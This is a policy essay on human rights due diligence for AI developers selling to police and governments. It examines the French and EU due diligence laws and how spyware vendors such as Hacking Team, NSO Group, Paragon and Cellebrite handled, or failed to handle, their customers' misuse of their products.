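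When deciding whether to stay or leave, a linked company should consider its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how crucial the relationship is, and whether leaving would itself harm people. It should use any leverage it has and, if that isn't enough, try to get more, perhaps by offering training or acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but a developer must first weigh the harm of leaving, since the police may also be using its model to trace missing children. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company must see improvement or decide whether to leave. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and accept the consequences of the connection.

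This test is reasonable, but it is so loose that a company wanting to stay can usually find a reason. It also fits suppliers better than customers. The Principles describe a relationship as crucial if it provides a product or service essential to the business, with no reasonable alternative source. A factory's relationship with the only supplier of a part fits that description, but the text offers little specific guidance for a developer that depends on a ministry's payments.

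The looseness matters less before a sale, because there is no relationship to end and nobody yet relies on the product. The developer can also gain leverage most easily at this stage, by writing it into the deal. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that the developer of a generative model has more insight into and leverage over its design than over when and where others deploy it. Conditions such as logging, limited features and an immediate right to suspend access give the developer some of the insight and leverage it would otherwise lack after deployment. A police force may have a legitimate need for secrecy that leads it to reject one of these conditions, but if it rejects all of them, the developer will have no way to notice or stop misuse and should probably not sell.

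If a company refuses to sell to the police, they may buy from a competitor instead. Allison-Hope and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google, compare this to one company selling a fossil fuel asset to another, which moves the risk without reducing it. The comparison is a fair warning that refusing may not reduce the risk, and it supports common standards among suppliers. But it is a poor reason to make the sale, since every supplier could use the same excuse, and the Principles hold each company responsible for its own involvement.

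### Does due diligence change conduct?

Much of the evidence concerns whether companies have a due diligence procedure at all. *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (Smit, Bright and colleagues, 2020), prepared for the European Commission, combined desk research, country reports and interviews with surveys of more than 630 stakeholders, including 334 businesses. According to EU Reporter, only one business in three was carrying out due diligence on human rights and environmental impacts. Companies reported this themselves, and a company could count itself as carrying out due diligence because it had sent its suppliers a questionnaire. Smit and Bright (2020), in *Human Rights and Environmental Due Diligence as a Standard of Care*, stress the need to go beyond such a "tick-box" approach.

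France is a better test because it made due diligence compulsory for some companies and not others. Its 2017 Duty of Vigilance Law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages. Researchers can compare how covered and exempt companies changed after the law passed, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups would have changed in the same way without the law, any gap that opens between them is the law's effect.

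Lafarre and Rombouts made this comparison in *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), using commercial ratings from 2014 to 2020. They found signs that the law improved companies' human rights scores, mainly among those that had been doing least. They repeated the analysis with 2025 data in *Civil Liability for Lead Firms in GVCs* and again found improvement mainly among low scorers, although the ratings provider had substantially revised its scores since the first study.

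Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster (2026), in *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, used the same method but got a different result. They found no significant improvement in covered companies' environmental, social and governance scores from two providers, LSEG and S&P Global. Several social and environmental scores fell relative to those of exempt companies, particularly where the law had increased the risk of being sued. The sample was small because many French companies had no ratings for the period.

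Scores can fall without conduct getting worse. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that the law may have made information about existing problems more honest. Companies may also have stopped tailoring their policies to the rating agencies' methods and started tailoring them to the courts. Rising scores are just as ambiguous. According to Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues, Lafarre and Rombouts now think the improvements they found most likely reflect better procedures and disclosure, with little change in underlying human rights performance.

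Both teams therefore have evidence about paperwork, and they disagree about what it shows. Ratings don't measure harm, which would require counting outcomes such as injuries, evictions or wrongful arrests before and after the law. Researchers could study companies' actual conduct under an Indian law because it set a target for social spending of 2% of profits, and they could track that spending. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues report that companies below the target spent more, while companies already above it cut back towards it. The French law sets no such target, so there is less risk that companies will treat a minimum as a maximum.

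Outsiders have used the French law to challenge companies' plans. The Asser Institute's *Is mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence a paper tiger* counts at least 16 formal notices, the first against the oil company TotalEnergies in 2019. It attributes weak plans to the law's general wording, a lack of official guidance and companies' fear of disclosing too much. Enforcement has been slow, but an appeal judgment against La Poste, the French postal company, set out more concrete expectations of what a plan must contain.

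Due diligence doesn't seem to ruin companies. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025) studied 11,504 French firms and found no evidence that France's due diligence law significantly affected their likelihood of making a profit. In a study by Durach and Wang that ESCP Business School summarises, the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable. But these results concern companies questioning suppliers they pay, whereas an AI developer questioning a police force hopes to be paid by it, and would lose the whole contract by acting on a bad answer. The French evidence can't show how many companies would accept that loss. Germany has since passed a Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, whose name indicates the same focus on suppliers.

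The Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, deals with a problem closer to the one AI developers face. It sets standards for protecting free expression and privacy and assesses companies through its own process. Its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* treats government purchasing as one way states influence how companies build and deploy AI. IHRB recommends that Anthropic join the forum. Membership could expose a developer's sales decisions to some outside scrutiny, but a favourable assessment would only be evidence about the company's process, and the people a government targets might be no better off.

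### How far the law follows a product after sale

In the police example, the harm comes after the sale, and due diligence laws barely cover harm at that stage. Lafarre and Rombouts explain that the French duty covers a company's own activities, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established commercial relationship. Customers are not on that list, so a victim of police misuse would have to argue that selling the model was one of the developer's own activities.

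The EU adopted its own rules in *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The directive applies to a company's "chain of activities". This is broad on the supply side, where it includes design, raw materials and manufacturing. On the customer side it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company, so it does not cover a police force's use of a model. The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and dual-use goods under export control once a government has authorised the export.

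A victim's lawyer could still argue that careless selling is a fault in the developer's own operations, which the directive requires companies to examine. In support, the lawyer could point out that the measures a company may have to take include changes to "design and distribution practices", and that the directive counts people whose rights a product could affect as stakeholders. But the case would probably be hard to win, because legislators who wanted to cover customers' use are unlikely to have defined the customer side so narrowly. Wider coverage would also leave a gap, since the directive never obliges a business partner to disclose classified information.

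*Caught on camera*, a study of European surveillance cameras in Iran by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, makes the case for due diligence that covers how products are used. It warns that camera makers and investors who don't check where their products end up risk contributing to severe abuses by repressive governments. National legislators have some room to respond, because the directive lets member states adopt more specific rules for particular products, services or situations.

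The 2024 text already had this gap. The cutbacks, to which member states gave final approval in February 2026, reduced the number of companies covered and softened the consequences they face. The directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Google and Microsoft far exceed the threshold, while a younger developer will reach it only when its European sales are large enough.

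The amendments also deleted the EU-wide basis for civil liability, so a victim's right to sue now depends on national law, and set the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover. When other measures against a harmful partner fail, a company must stop expanding the relationship and, if the governing law allows, suspend it. It may continue if suspension would do manifestly more harm, and it faces no penalty merely for continuing while it can reasonably expect an improvement plan to work. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026) calls the changes a "massive rollback" but describes the surviving duty as a landmark. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029, according to CDX (2026).

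Export control covers part of what the directive omits. Dombek explains in *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines* that, under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs approval for cyber-surveillance items if it knows or suspects that they could be used in human rights violations, even if the items are on no control list. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cybersurveillance Exporters* adds that a mere possibility of misuse doesn't trigger the duty, although an exporter may not use passivity as an excuse. The rule could cover a purpose-built interception system, but a general-purpose language model may not count as a cyber-surveillance item, and a sale to the police in the developer's own country is not an export.

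### When the law permits the harm

The law rarely forbids the sale, but under the Guiding Principles legality is not a sufficient standard for the developer. A company's responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws", and where national law conflicts with human rights principles, the company should follow the principles as far as it can.

In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) apply human rights due diligence to clauses that allow all lawful uses. They first argue that national law can fall short of human rights law. The United States has no federal privacy statute, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad that also collects large volumes of Americans' data. A company that accepts every lawful use therefore accepts some that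 may violate human rights law.

They also argue that a government may show that it doesn't intend to obey its own laws, and cite the dismantling of the US Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. This is a weaker objection to a clause limiting the contract to lawful uses, because a government that breaks the law also breaks that clause, and it might break a human rights clause just as readily. The argument is a better reason to check the customer and keep the power to suspend access.

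Finally, they argue that a developer that agrees to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a government with harsher laws. The developer could answer that it trusts American courts more, but it would then be judging governments, which relying only on legality was meant to avoid.

The objection to such due diligence is that it gives companies a political role. Governments have legal duties to their citizens, while a developer answers to its owners, and nobody elected its executives to decide which police powers are acceptable. Allison-Hope and Levine acknowledge the appeal of this view, and IHRB agrees with Anthropic that strategic decisions about war belong to legitimate governments. They reply that human rights are a public, international standard, which constrains a company more than its founder's idea of ethics or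 "democratic values" would.

That reply works well for flagrant abuses. If a police force wants help to find and torture dissidents, a developer can refuse without relying on a political theory. The reply works less well for surveillance, which human rights law permits when it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. To judge whether searching a city's phone records is proportionate to a terrorist threat, the developer would need facts that the police may be right to keep secret, and two careful courts might disagree.

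It also matters whether the law permits a use or compels the company to support it. A law that allows the police to search phone records doesn't usually oblige a developer to sell them a model. A developer that declines breaks no law, and the police can still do the search some other way. The charge of playing politics is more serious when only two or three companies can supply what the police need, because if all of them refused, they would in practice decide whether the police could do the search.

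## How spyware vendors' promises about their customers failed

Some spyware vendors had human rights policies years before AI developers faced the same questions about their government customers. One vendor, NSO Group, adopted nearly every step of the UN due diligence procedure. But *Hidden risk is the most expensive*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's guide for investors, examined 41 surveillance companies in March 2025 and found that 80% had no public human rights policy.

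Hacking Team in Italy and NSO in Israel made detailed promises about their customers, which outsiders can compare with what those customers did. Gamma, the British-German business behind the FinFisher spyware, promised little beyond obeying export law, and officials in both countries eventually examined its sales.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team sold Remote Control System, a program that let its operator take over a phone or computer. It published a customer policy in 2013. In its *Partner Policy*, a companion document for resellers, the company promised to review each potential customer for "objective evidence or credible concerns" that the technology would help the customer violate human rights. It also said it had set up a panel of technical experts and legal advisers, "unique in our industry", to review potential sales.

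Hacking Team's customer policy also covered conduct after the sale. According to Citizen Lab's *Open letter to Hacking Team*, the policy referred to contractual limits on misuse, investigations of reported abuse, and auditing features that let "administrators" monitor how an agency used the system. Those administrators presumably worked for the agency, which would then have been auditing itself.

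Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that traces spyware attacks, had already reported that someone used Hacking Team's software in December 2013 against journalists at ESAT, an Ethiopian broadcaster run from abroad. It later found new attacks on ESAT journalists and concluded that one government body was behind both sets of attacks, possibly Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency. If Hacking Team investigated after the first report, as its policy promised, the investigation did not stop the attacks.

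In July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails and documents. The Intercept (2015) reported that the files showed the company sold only to governments, with rare exceptions, so it largely kept that promise. But it left those governments to decide whether their use of the software was legal.

According to Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack*, Sudan became a Hacking Team customer in 2012, despite a UN arms embargo. In June 2014 the UN panel monitoring the embargo asked the company whether it had sold to Sudan. Hacking Team suspended the account in November and then replied that it had no active contracts there. When the panel asked about past contracts, the company did not answer.

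The leaked files also pointed to a sale to a Russian state-owned maker of military radar, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It is less clear whether either sale was illegal, since the UN panel said only that the software "may potentially" fall under the Sudan embargo. Hacking Team (2015) replied that every sale had complied with the regulations in force at the time.

Hacking Team (2015) told Human Rights Watch in a letter that it had suspended its relationship with Ethiopia in 2014 and ended it in 2015, and that it had followed its customer policy. A representative told Vice that the company had stopped working with customers who broke their contracts, but refused to name any. The Ethiopian and Sudanese suspensions suggest that this was true, but both came after outsiders had started asking questions, and neither the review panel nor the auditing features seems to have flagged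 either customer.

### Gamma and FinFisher

Gamma said that it sold only to governments and complied with British, German and American export controls. In February 2013 Privacy International and four other groups complained to the UK's national contact point for the OECD guidelines. They alleged that Gamma had supplied FinFisher to Bahrain, whose government used it against activists.

The contact point published its final statement two years later. It could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not uphold the allegations that depended on the sale. But it found that Gamma lacked the human rights policy and due diligence that the guidelines call for. In August 2014, before the statement came out, a hacker had published internal Gamma files. The campaign group Bahrain Watch found support requests from a Bahraini customer in them.

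A contact point cannot obtain such files itself. *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (Lubin, 2023) quotes a UN special rapporteur who called the system "toothless" because it cannot compel evidence or require a company to take part.

German prosecutors had stronger powers. In 2017 a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition march spread FinFisher's spyware, by then made by a separate Munich company. Four organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises in 2020. The company became insolvent in 2022. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former executives with selling the software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence. The alleged crime was selling without a licence, so prosecutors could not have brought this case over a licensed sale, whatever the customer did with the software.

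### NSO Group's policy and its own figures

NSO Group's Pegasus spyware can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The company adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a due diligence procedure in April 2020. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) describes the company as the first in its industry to work towards full alignment with the UN Guiding Principles.

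NSO Group first gives the customer's country a score from 1 to 100. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) lists the nine public indices behind the score, on topics such as press freedom, the rule of law and corruption. Staff then place the proposed sale in a category from A to D, based on factors such as the product, the type of agency and the length of the licence. The score and category together give a risk level, which determines how much checking follows. In 2021 NSO raised the minimum country score from 20 to 25.

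A country that scores 30 can therefore still buy from NSO, which classes the sale as only moderate risk if it falls in category A or B. Outsiders can't easily judge whether 30 is alarmingly low, because NSO devised the scale and doesn't publish the scores. NSO says it won't do business with 58 countries, but it doesn't name them.

At NSO, people who stood to gain from a sale also had a large say in approving it. The management committee that reviewed every deal consisted of the chief executive, the head of the client business and the general counsel. A board committee could veto the riskier sales. In 2021 its chair, whom NSO described as an independent adviser, was also a senior adviser to Novalpina Capital, the investment firm then backing NSO. By 2023 the board committee's one independent director was a media-law scholar whom NSO had earlier listed as an external human rights adviser.

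NSO's reports contain figures that few other vendors have published, although the latest edition stops doing so.

| | 2021 report | 2023 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries | Not given |
| New business refused on human rights grounds | About 15% of Pegasus opportunities, May 2020 to April 2021 | About 10% of opportunities since 2021 | Not given |
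| Customers cut off | 5 after misuse investigations since 2016, and 5 over other human rights concerns | 6 suspended or terminated after investigations | Not given |
| Revenue lost through cut-offs | Over $100 million | $57 million | |

If these figures are accurate, NSO's policy had some effect, and Lubin's claim that the company met none of its commitments seems too sweeping given how much business it gave up. But the figures come from NSO, which names no customer it refused or cut off, so outsiders can't check them. Amnesty International wrote in *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* that the 2021 report "reads more like a sales brochure".

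NSO Group wrote in that edition that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. That figure is suspect because it counts only the misuse that somebody noticed and reported, and spyware is designed so that its targets don't notice it. The later figures suggest a much larger problem. In about three years, NSO cut off six of its roughly 60 customers, or about one in ten, because it had found possible "systematic" misuse.

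NSO published its latest report on 7 January 2026. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* says that NSO cited its contribution to the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and the UK to curb the misuse of spyware, as evidence of responsible conduct. British and French officials said they had not invited the company, and one British official said that replying to a consultation did not amount to committing to the process or participating in it. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, complained that NSO offered no evidence of its enforcement and no list of countries it had left because of abuse. These omissions matter more than the boasting about diplomacy, because the earlier reports at least made claims that critics could test.

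### What NSO's customers did

NSO's customers were already targeting journalists and activists before 2019, so the fairest test of the policy is what happened afterwards. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists forensic findings from several countries. In El Salvador, examiners identified Pegasus attacks on 35 journalists in 2020 and 2021. In Jordan, reported targets between 2019 and 2023 included 35 journalists, lawyers and activists, and forensic analysis confirmed most of the infections. In Bahrain, examiners identified an attack on a human rights activist in 2021.

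These cases are better evidence than the Pegasus Project, the most famous investigation of NSO. In July 2021, weeks after NSO's first transparency report, a consortium of journalists revealed a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers believed to interest NSO's customers. NSO told the consortium that the figure was "exaggerated" and that this could not be a list of Pegasus targets, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. Lubin accepts that nobody outside knows how many of the numbers NSO's customers attacked. That November, the US government still put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies it names.

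Serbia is the most telling recent case because the attacks continued despite repeated publicity. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that Pegasus had been used against two Serbian journalists, its third such finding about Serbian civil society in two years, according to The Record. In September 2026 *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported Citizen Lab's first confirmed Pegasus infection of that year. The following month Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified another victim, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. Investigators have found at least 14 people in Serbia who were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, though not all of them with Pegasus.

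NSO says it renews its due diligence on each customer every year. Whichever agency hacked the rector had either passed that review or kept its access despite it.

### Six ways the promises failed

NSO's vetting relied heavily on the customer's word. The company could look up a country's press freedom ranking, but its information about how a particular agency chose targets came mostly from interviews, questionnaires and signed assurances. It later added an "operator statement", in which the person installing Pegasus affirms that the installation is legal and names the authority that approved it. The statement won't stop an officer whose superiors ordered the abuse, though it may stop a careless one.

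*Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports an allegation by Poland's justice minister that Bogdan Święczkowski, then the national prosecutor, requested Pegasus surveillance of the lawyer and politician Roman Giertych and received weekly reports on Giertych's private conversations, including legally privileged ones. In December 2026, prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. If the allegation is true, a vendor that asked for official approval of the surveillance could have got it from the person abusing the system.

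Poland is also an EU member, so a vendor can't avoid the problem by selling only to democracies. A European Parliament committee, which Lubin quotes, concluded that governments inside the EU had used spyware on their own citizens for political purposes and to cover up corruption.

Vendors also let the customer's law determine what counted as misuse. Hacking Team openly left legality to the governments it supplied, much as an AI developer does when it accepts an all-lawful-uses clause. NSO's contracts were better because their definitions of terrorism and serious crime prevailed over conflicting domestic law, and they forbade customers to target people for their political opinions. But "serious crimes" included financial crimes, so a government could justify spying on a newspaper editor by opening a tax investigation.

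In practice, NSO Group still relied heavily on local law when it investigated customers. It describes a 2020 investigation in which its staff met senior officials of the accused agency and had a law firm in the country review local law. They concluded that the agency had kept to its contract, including the human rights terms. That may have been correct, but NSO does not name the country or the target, and a surveillance law that allowed abuse could have led to the same conclusion.

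NSO Group needs a customer's cooperation to investigate a complaint against that customer. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activities that the customer can't alter. This should make misuse easy to prove, but NSO opens the log only "with the customer's permission". It can suspend a customer that refuses, although its wording has softened from 2021, when it wrote that refusing to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension", to 2023, when it wrote that refusal "can result in" suspension.

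NSO received 12 reports of possible misuse in 2020, and outsiders prompted all but one. It fully investigated five and dropped the other seven after a preliminary review, either because it had too little information or because the report clearly didn't concern its product. The company therefore depended on journalists and researchers to discover abuse, and then on the accused agency to confirm it. An AI developer that hosts its model is better placed, since it can keep its own logs and read them without asking the customer. It loses this advantage if it agrees to run the model on a classified network where its staff can't see the requests.

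The riskiest buyers offered a great deal of money. By NSO's account, the roughly 10% of opportunities it refused on human rights grounds made up about 35% of the value of the deals submitted for review. If both percentages describe the same set of deals, the average refused deal was nearly five times as large as the average accepted one. Each customer that NSO cut off had been worth roughly $10 million in revenue. NSO deserves some credit for these refusals, but a vendor could gain a lot of revenue by screening buyers slightly less strictly.

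Lubin argues that competition makes this worse, because a vendor that imposes restrictions will struggle to find buyers as long as another company sells an equivalent product without them. Developers of the best AI models may face less of this pressure because their models have fewer close substitutes, but the pressure will grow as rivals catch up.

Secrecy kept outsiders from checking any of this. NSO says that confidentiality prevents it from telling victims what it found, or even confirming that a government is its customer. When a Human Rights Watch employee in Lebanon reported an attack, NSO replied that it was "not aware of any active customer" using its technology against the organisation's staff. Hacking Team had similarly told the UN that it had no active contracts in Sudan. Neither denial covered customers whose contracts had already ended.

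Governments protected this secrecy too. Israel seized documents from NSO before an American court could order the company to produce them, then banned the press from reporting the seizure, according to an investigation described in The Record. Victims face similar obstacles in their own countries. The European Parliament committee, which Lubin quotes, describes authorities who refuse to release files and prosecutors who then decline to investigate because the victim has too little evidence.

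Finally, vendors treated an export licence as proof that a sale was ethical. Hacking Team answered its critics in July 2015 by saying that Italy now reviewed all its sales. NSO cited its "stringent export licensing requirements" in its 2026 report. Krapiva replied, according to The Record, that Israel, which issues the licences for Pegasus, has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. A government may also have diplomatic reasons to license a sale to an abusive ally. NSO itself undermined the argument that a licence proves a sale is ethical when it said in 2023 that it had dropped some customers with valid licences after its own checks revealed new risks.

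### The vendors' defence

Vendors argue that spyware prevents serious crime, and sometimes it probably does. NSO's 2023 report quotes an unnamed Western European agency that used Pegasus to read kidnappers' phones and choose the moment to free their hostages. Lubin, who opposes a ban on spyware, considers such investigations vital when the agency works under the rule of law. NSO also complains, fairly, that researchers publish the abuses while police forces keep their successes secret.

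But the same secrecy keeps some victims from learning that they were hacked, so the public record may understate both the benefits and the harm. The vendors promised both to support uses such as rescuing hostages and to prevent uses such as hacking journalists. Successful rescues don't excuse the hacking of journalists or show that the vendors prevented it.

Spyware vendors also point to the contracts they have ended. Hacking Team dropped Ethiopia and Sudan, and NSO says it has cut off more than ten customers since 2016. These decisions cost money, which makes them better evidence of restraint than a written policy. But they came late, and ending a contract protects only the agency's future targets, not people whose messages it has already read.

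Vendors' main defence is that they can't see what their customers do. In 2021 NSO Group said of Pegasus that it "has no visibility into its usage". If that is true, the company could hardly have noticed misuse before a journalist or researcher did.

Evidence from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, over attacks on about 1,400 WhatsApp users, contradicts the broadest version of this claim. Court filings obtained by The Record quote Yaron Shohat, NSO's chief operating officer at the time of the attacks and later its chief executive, as saying that customers did not operate the installation step, which he called "a matter for NSO and the system". Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) examines company documents from the case and describes a network operations centre where NSO staff monitor customers' systems for faults and security alerts.

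A narrower version of the defence could still be true, that NSO ran much of the machinery without reading anyone's messages. Its 2018 product description told customers that these staff "cannot view any collected target or operational-related data". In December 2026, Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had collected with Pegasus. Starks reports that NSO has long denied this kind of access and did not respond to requests for comment on Tusk's allegation. Nobody has published proof that NSO had such access, but Amnesty found evidence that Intellexa, which makes the rival spyware Predator, retained remote access to its customers' systems.

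Even the narrow defence doesn't excuse NSO from enforcing its rules, because a vendor can restrict targets without reading what the spyware collects. By 2023 Pegasus checked each target's device against a "blocklist" and uninstalled itself if it found a match. NSO hasn't published who is on the list, but the rector of the University of Belgrade was presumably not on it. By then NSO had also built a "kill switch" that let it shut down a customer's whole system remotely.

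## Cutting off a customer after misuse

NSO's kill switch let it cut off a customer, but the company still had to find out about the misuse and decide to give up the customer's business. Most spyware vendors can disable a customer's system over time without a switch, by withholding updates. Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that customers usually depend on the vendor to find new ones.

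In 2025, three suppliers each reportedly stopped serving a state customer over misuse: the spyware maker Paragon in Italy, the phone-forensics company Cellebrite in Serbia, and Microsoft in Israel.

### Paragon and Italy

The Israeli company Paragon Solutions makes Graphite, spyware that copies messages from a target's phone. The company told Italian parliamentarians that it sells only to public bodies in states that can guarantee respect for human rights. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI, both became customers in 2023. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees them, later examined the contracts and reported in its *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) that the terms prohibited using Graphite on journalists and human rights activists.

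WhatsApp, rather than Paragon, discovered the attacks. Its security team noticed suspicious activity in October 2024. On 11 December the team found the flaw that Graphite was exploiting, and it closed the flaw six days later. WhatsApp warned the affected users on 31 January 2025. Seven of them had Italian numbers, including Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage. The press soon named others, including Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of the sea-rescue charity Mediterranea Saving Humans.

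Paragon and the Italian authorities disagree about what happened next. LaPresse's *Spyware media Paragon ends relationship with Italy* (2025) reports that an anonymous source told the Guardian that Paragon suspended the contract on the day of the warnings and ended it on 5 February, after determining that Italy had broken the terms. In ANSA's *Govt has already provided all Paragon declassified info* (2025), a government minister, Luca Ciriani, denied that Paragon had ended the relationship. COPASIR heard that the company and the two agencies agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets until the committee had finished its inquiry.

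The contracts ended, but accounts again differ on how. In June 2025 Paragon said that it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had cancelled the contracts when the authorities declined. Italian intelligence sources replied that the two sides had signed a document on 12 April ending the relationship "without any further demands or obligations", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*. They denied that Paragon had ever ended the contracts unilaterally over illegal conduct.

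The claim that Paragon ended everything within five days is the hardest to believe. Agreeing on 14 February not to add new targets would have had little point if the contract had ended nine days earlier. In its own June statement, Paragon also said the cancellation came after the check was refused, and it would have had less need of a check if it had already established the breach. But the government's version has changed too. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) interprets the committee as finding that the agencies terminated the contract themselves. The committee's wording is vaguer, referring to a decision to terminate without naming who made it.

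Paragon needed the check because, as its representatives told COPASIR, it does not know whom its customers target. Graphite records each operation in an audit log that the customer can't delete, but the log sits on the customer's own servers. The agencies refused to let Paragon inspect it. Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* quotes them calling the proposal "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology". Any intelligence service would probably object to a foreign company reading its logs. Because the agencies refused, Paragon could cut Italy off but couldn't establish whether Italy had done what it was accused of.

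On 7 May 2025, COPASIR members searched the logs for Cancellato's number, found nothing, and concluded that Italian intelligence had not used Graphite on him. Osservatorio Nessuno objects that anyone with sufficient access to the servers could have altered the logs in the months since the story broke, and that only an independent forensic examination could rule this out. There is no public evidence of tampering, but later findings make the objection harder to dismiss. In March 2026 prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato and two immigration activists at the same time in late 2024. Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026), in *Italy*, write that this suggests a single "infection campaign".

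The prosecutors' finding does not prove that an Italian agency hacked Cancellato, and the government denies any involvement. Paragon did not block its other customers from targeting Italian numbers, so a foreign government could have hacked him. In its *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026), COPASIR stood by its conclusion that it had found no violations.

Casarini's case shows how a customer can keep within a restriction by describing the target differently. COPASIR confirmed that the agencies had put Casarini and Caccia under surveillance, but accepted that this respected the contract because the agencies had targeted them over their possible role in irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. Read that way, a ban on targeting activists protects hardly anyone, since an agency will always have some other reason for its interest in them. The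 committee's dates are also puzzling, because it puts the end of the operation in May 2024 but the authorisation to use Graphite on Casarini in September.

The cut-off may have cost Paragon little. COPASIR kept the prices confidential, but AISI's contract would have expired in November 2025, about seven months after the April document. Paragon also had a reputation to protect with other buyers, including US immigration authorities. The committee did not report whether the agencies replaced Graphite with another product.

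In June 2025, Paragon said it would cooperate with any investigation if it received an official request (LaPresse, *Spyware Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case*, 2025). A year later, it had still not answered the requests that Italian magistrates sent through Israel (Violante, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*, 2026). That silence is hard to reconcile with Paragon's account of itself as the party that wanted the facts checked.

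### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, also Israeli, sells equipment that extracts data from a phone in the operator's possession, even without the passcode. Police forces use it in ordinary criminal cases. In December 2024, Amnesty International published forensic evidence that Serbian police and intelligence had used it on the phones of journalists and activists, in some cases to help install spyware. Serbia's intelligence agency, BIA, rejected the claims and said it worked within the law, according to International IDEA (2024).

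Cellebrite's review took about two months. On 25 February 2025 the company announced that it had found it appropriate to stop the use of its products by "the relevant customers at this time" (quoted in Amnesty International's *Serbia*, 2025). It did not name those customers or, according to heise online's *After Amnesty's accusations*, give any details of what the review had found. The phrase "at this time" leaves room to reinstate the customers, and Amnesty International urged the company to overhaul its due diligence before doing so.

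Outsiders know little about what Cellebrite could see. The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) says that the company had access to its technology in Serbia and confirmed Amnesty's findings. In its published statement, however, Cellebrite said that it had investigated each claim, but it did not say how, or that any particular claim was true. It may have examined records from the devices, or it may have found Amnesty's evidence convincing without doing so.

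The abuse continued during the review. According to the SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025), police held a student activist on 25 December after the activist tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and Amnesty International later found that someone had used a Cellebrite product to break into the activist's phone. Amnesty published this case three days after the suspension. A temporary suspension in December, pending the outcome of the review, might have prevented the break-in. Cellebrite would have had to act on an unproven allegation and interrupt legitimate investigations, though suspending only the accused units would have limited the disruption.

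The suspension removed one way to get into activists' phones, but the Pegasus attacks in Serbia, which don't require physical access to a phone, continued into 2026. Cellebrite has not said how much revenue it gave up.

The company had withdrawn from countries before. It stopped selling in Hong Kong and mainland China in 2020, citing a change in US export rules. It stopped selling in Russia and Belarus in March 2021, after human rights lawyers had publicised the use of its tools against opposition figures, and withdrew from Bangladesh later that year. But ending sales does not necessarily disable equipment a customer already has. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using Cellebrite's tools. The Serbian announcement was better because it covered use of the products as well as new sales.

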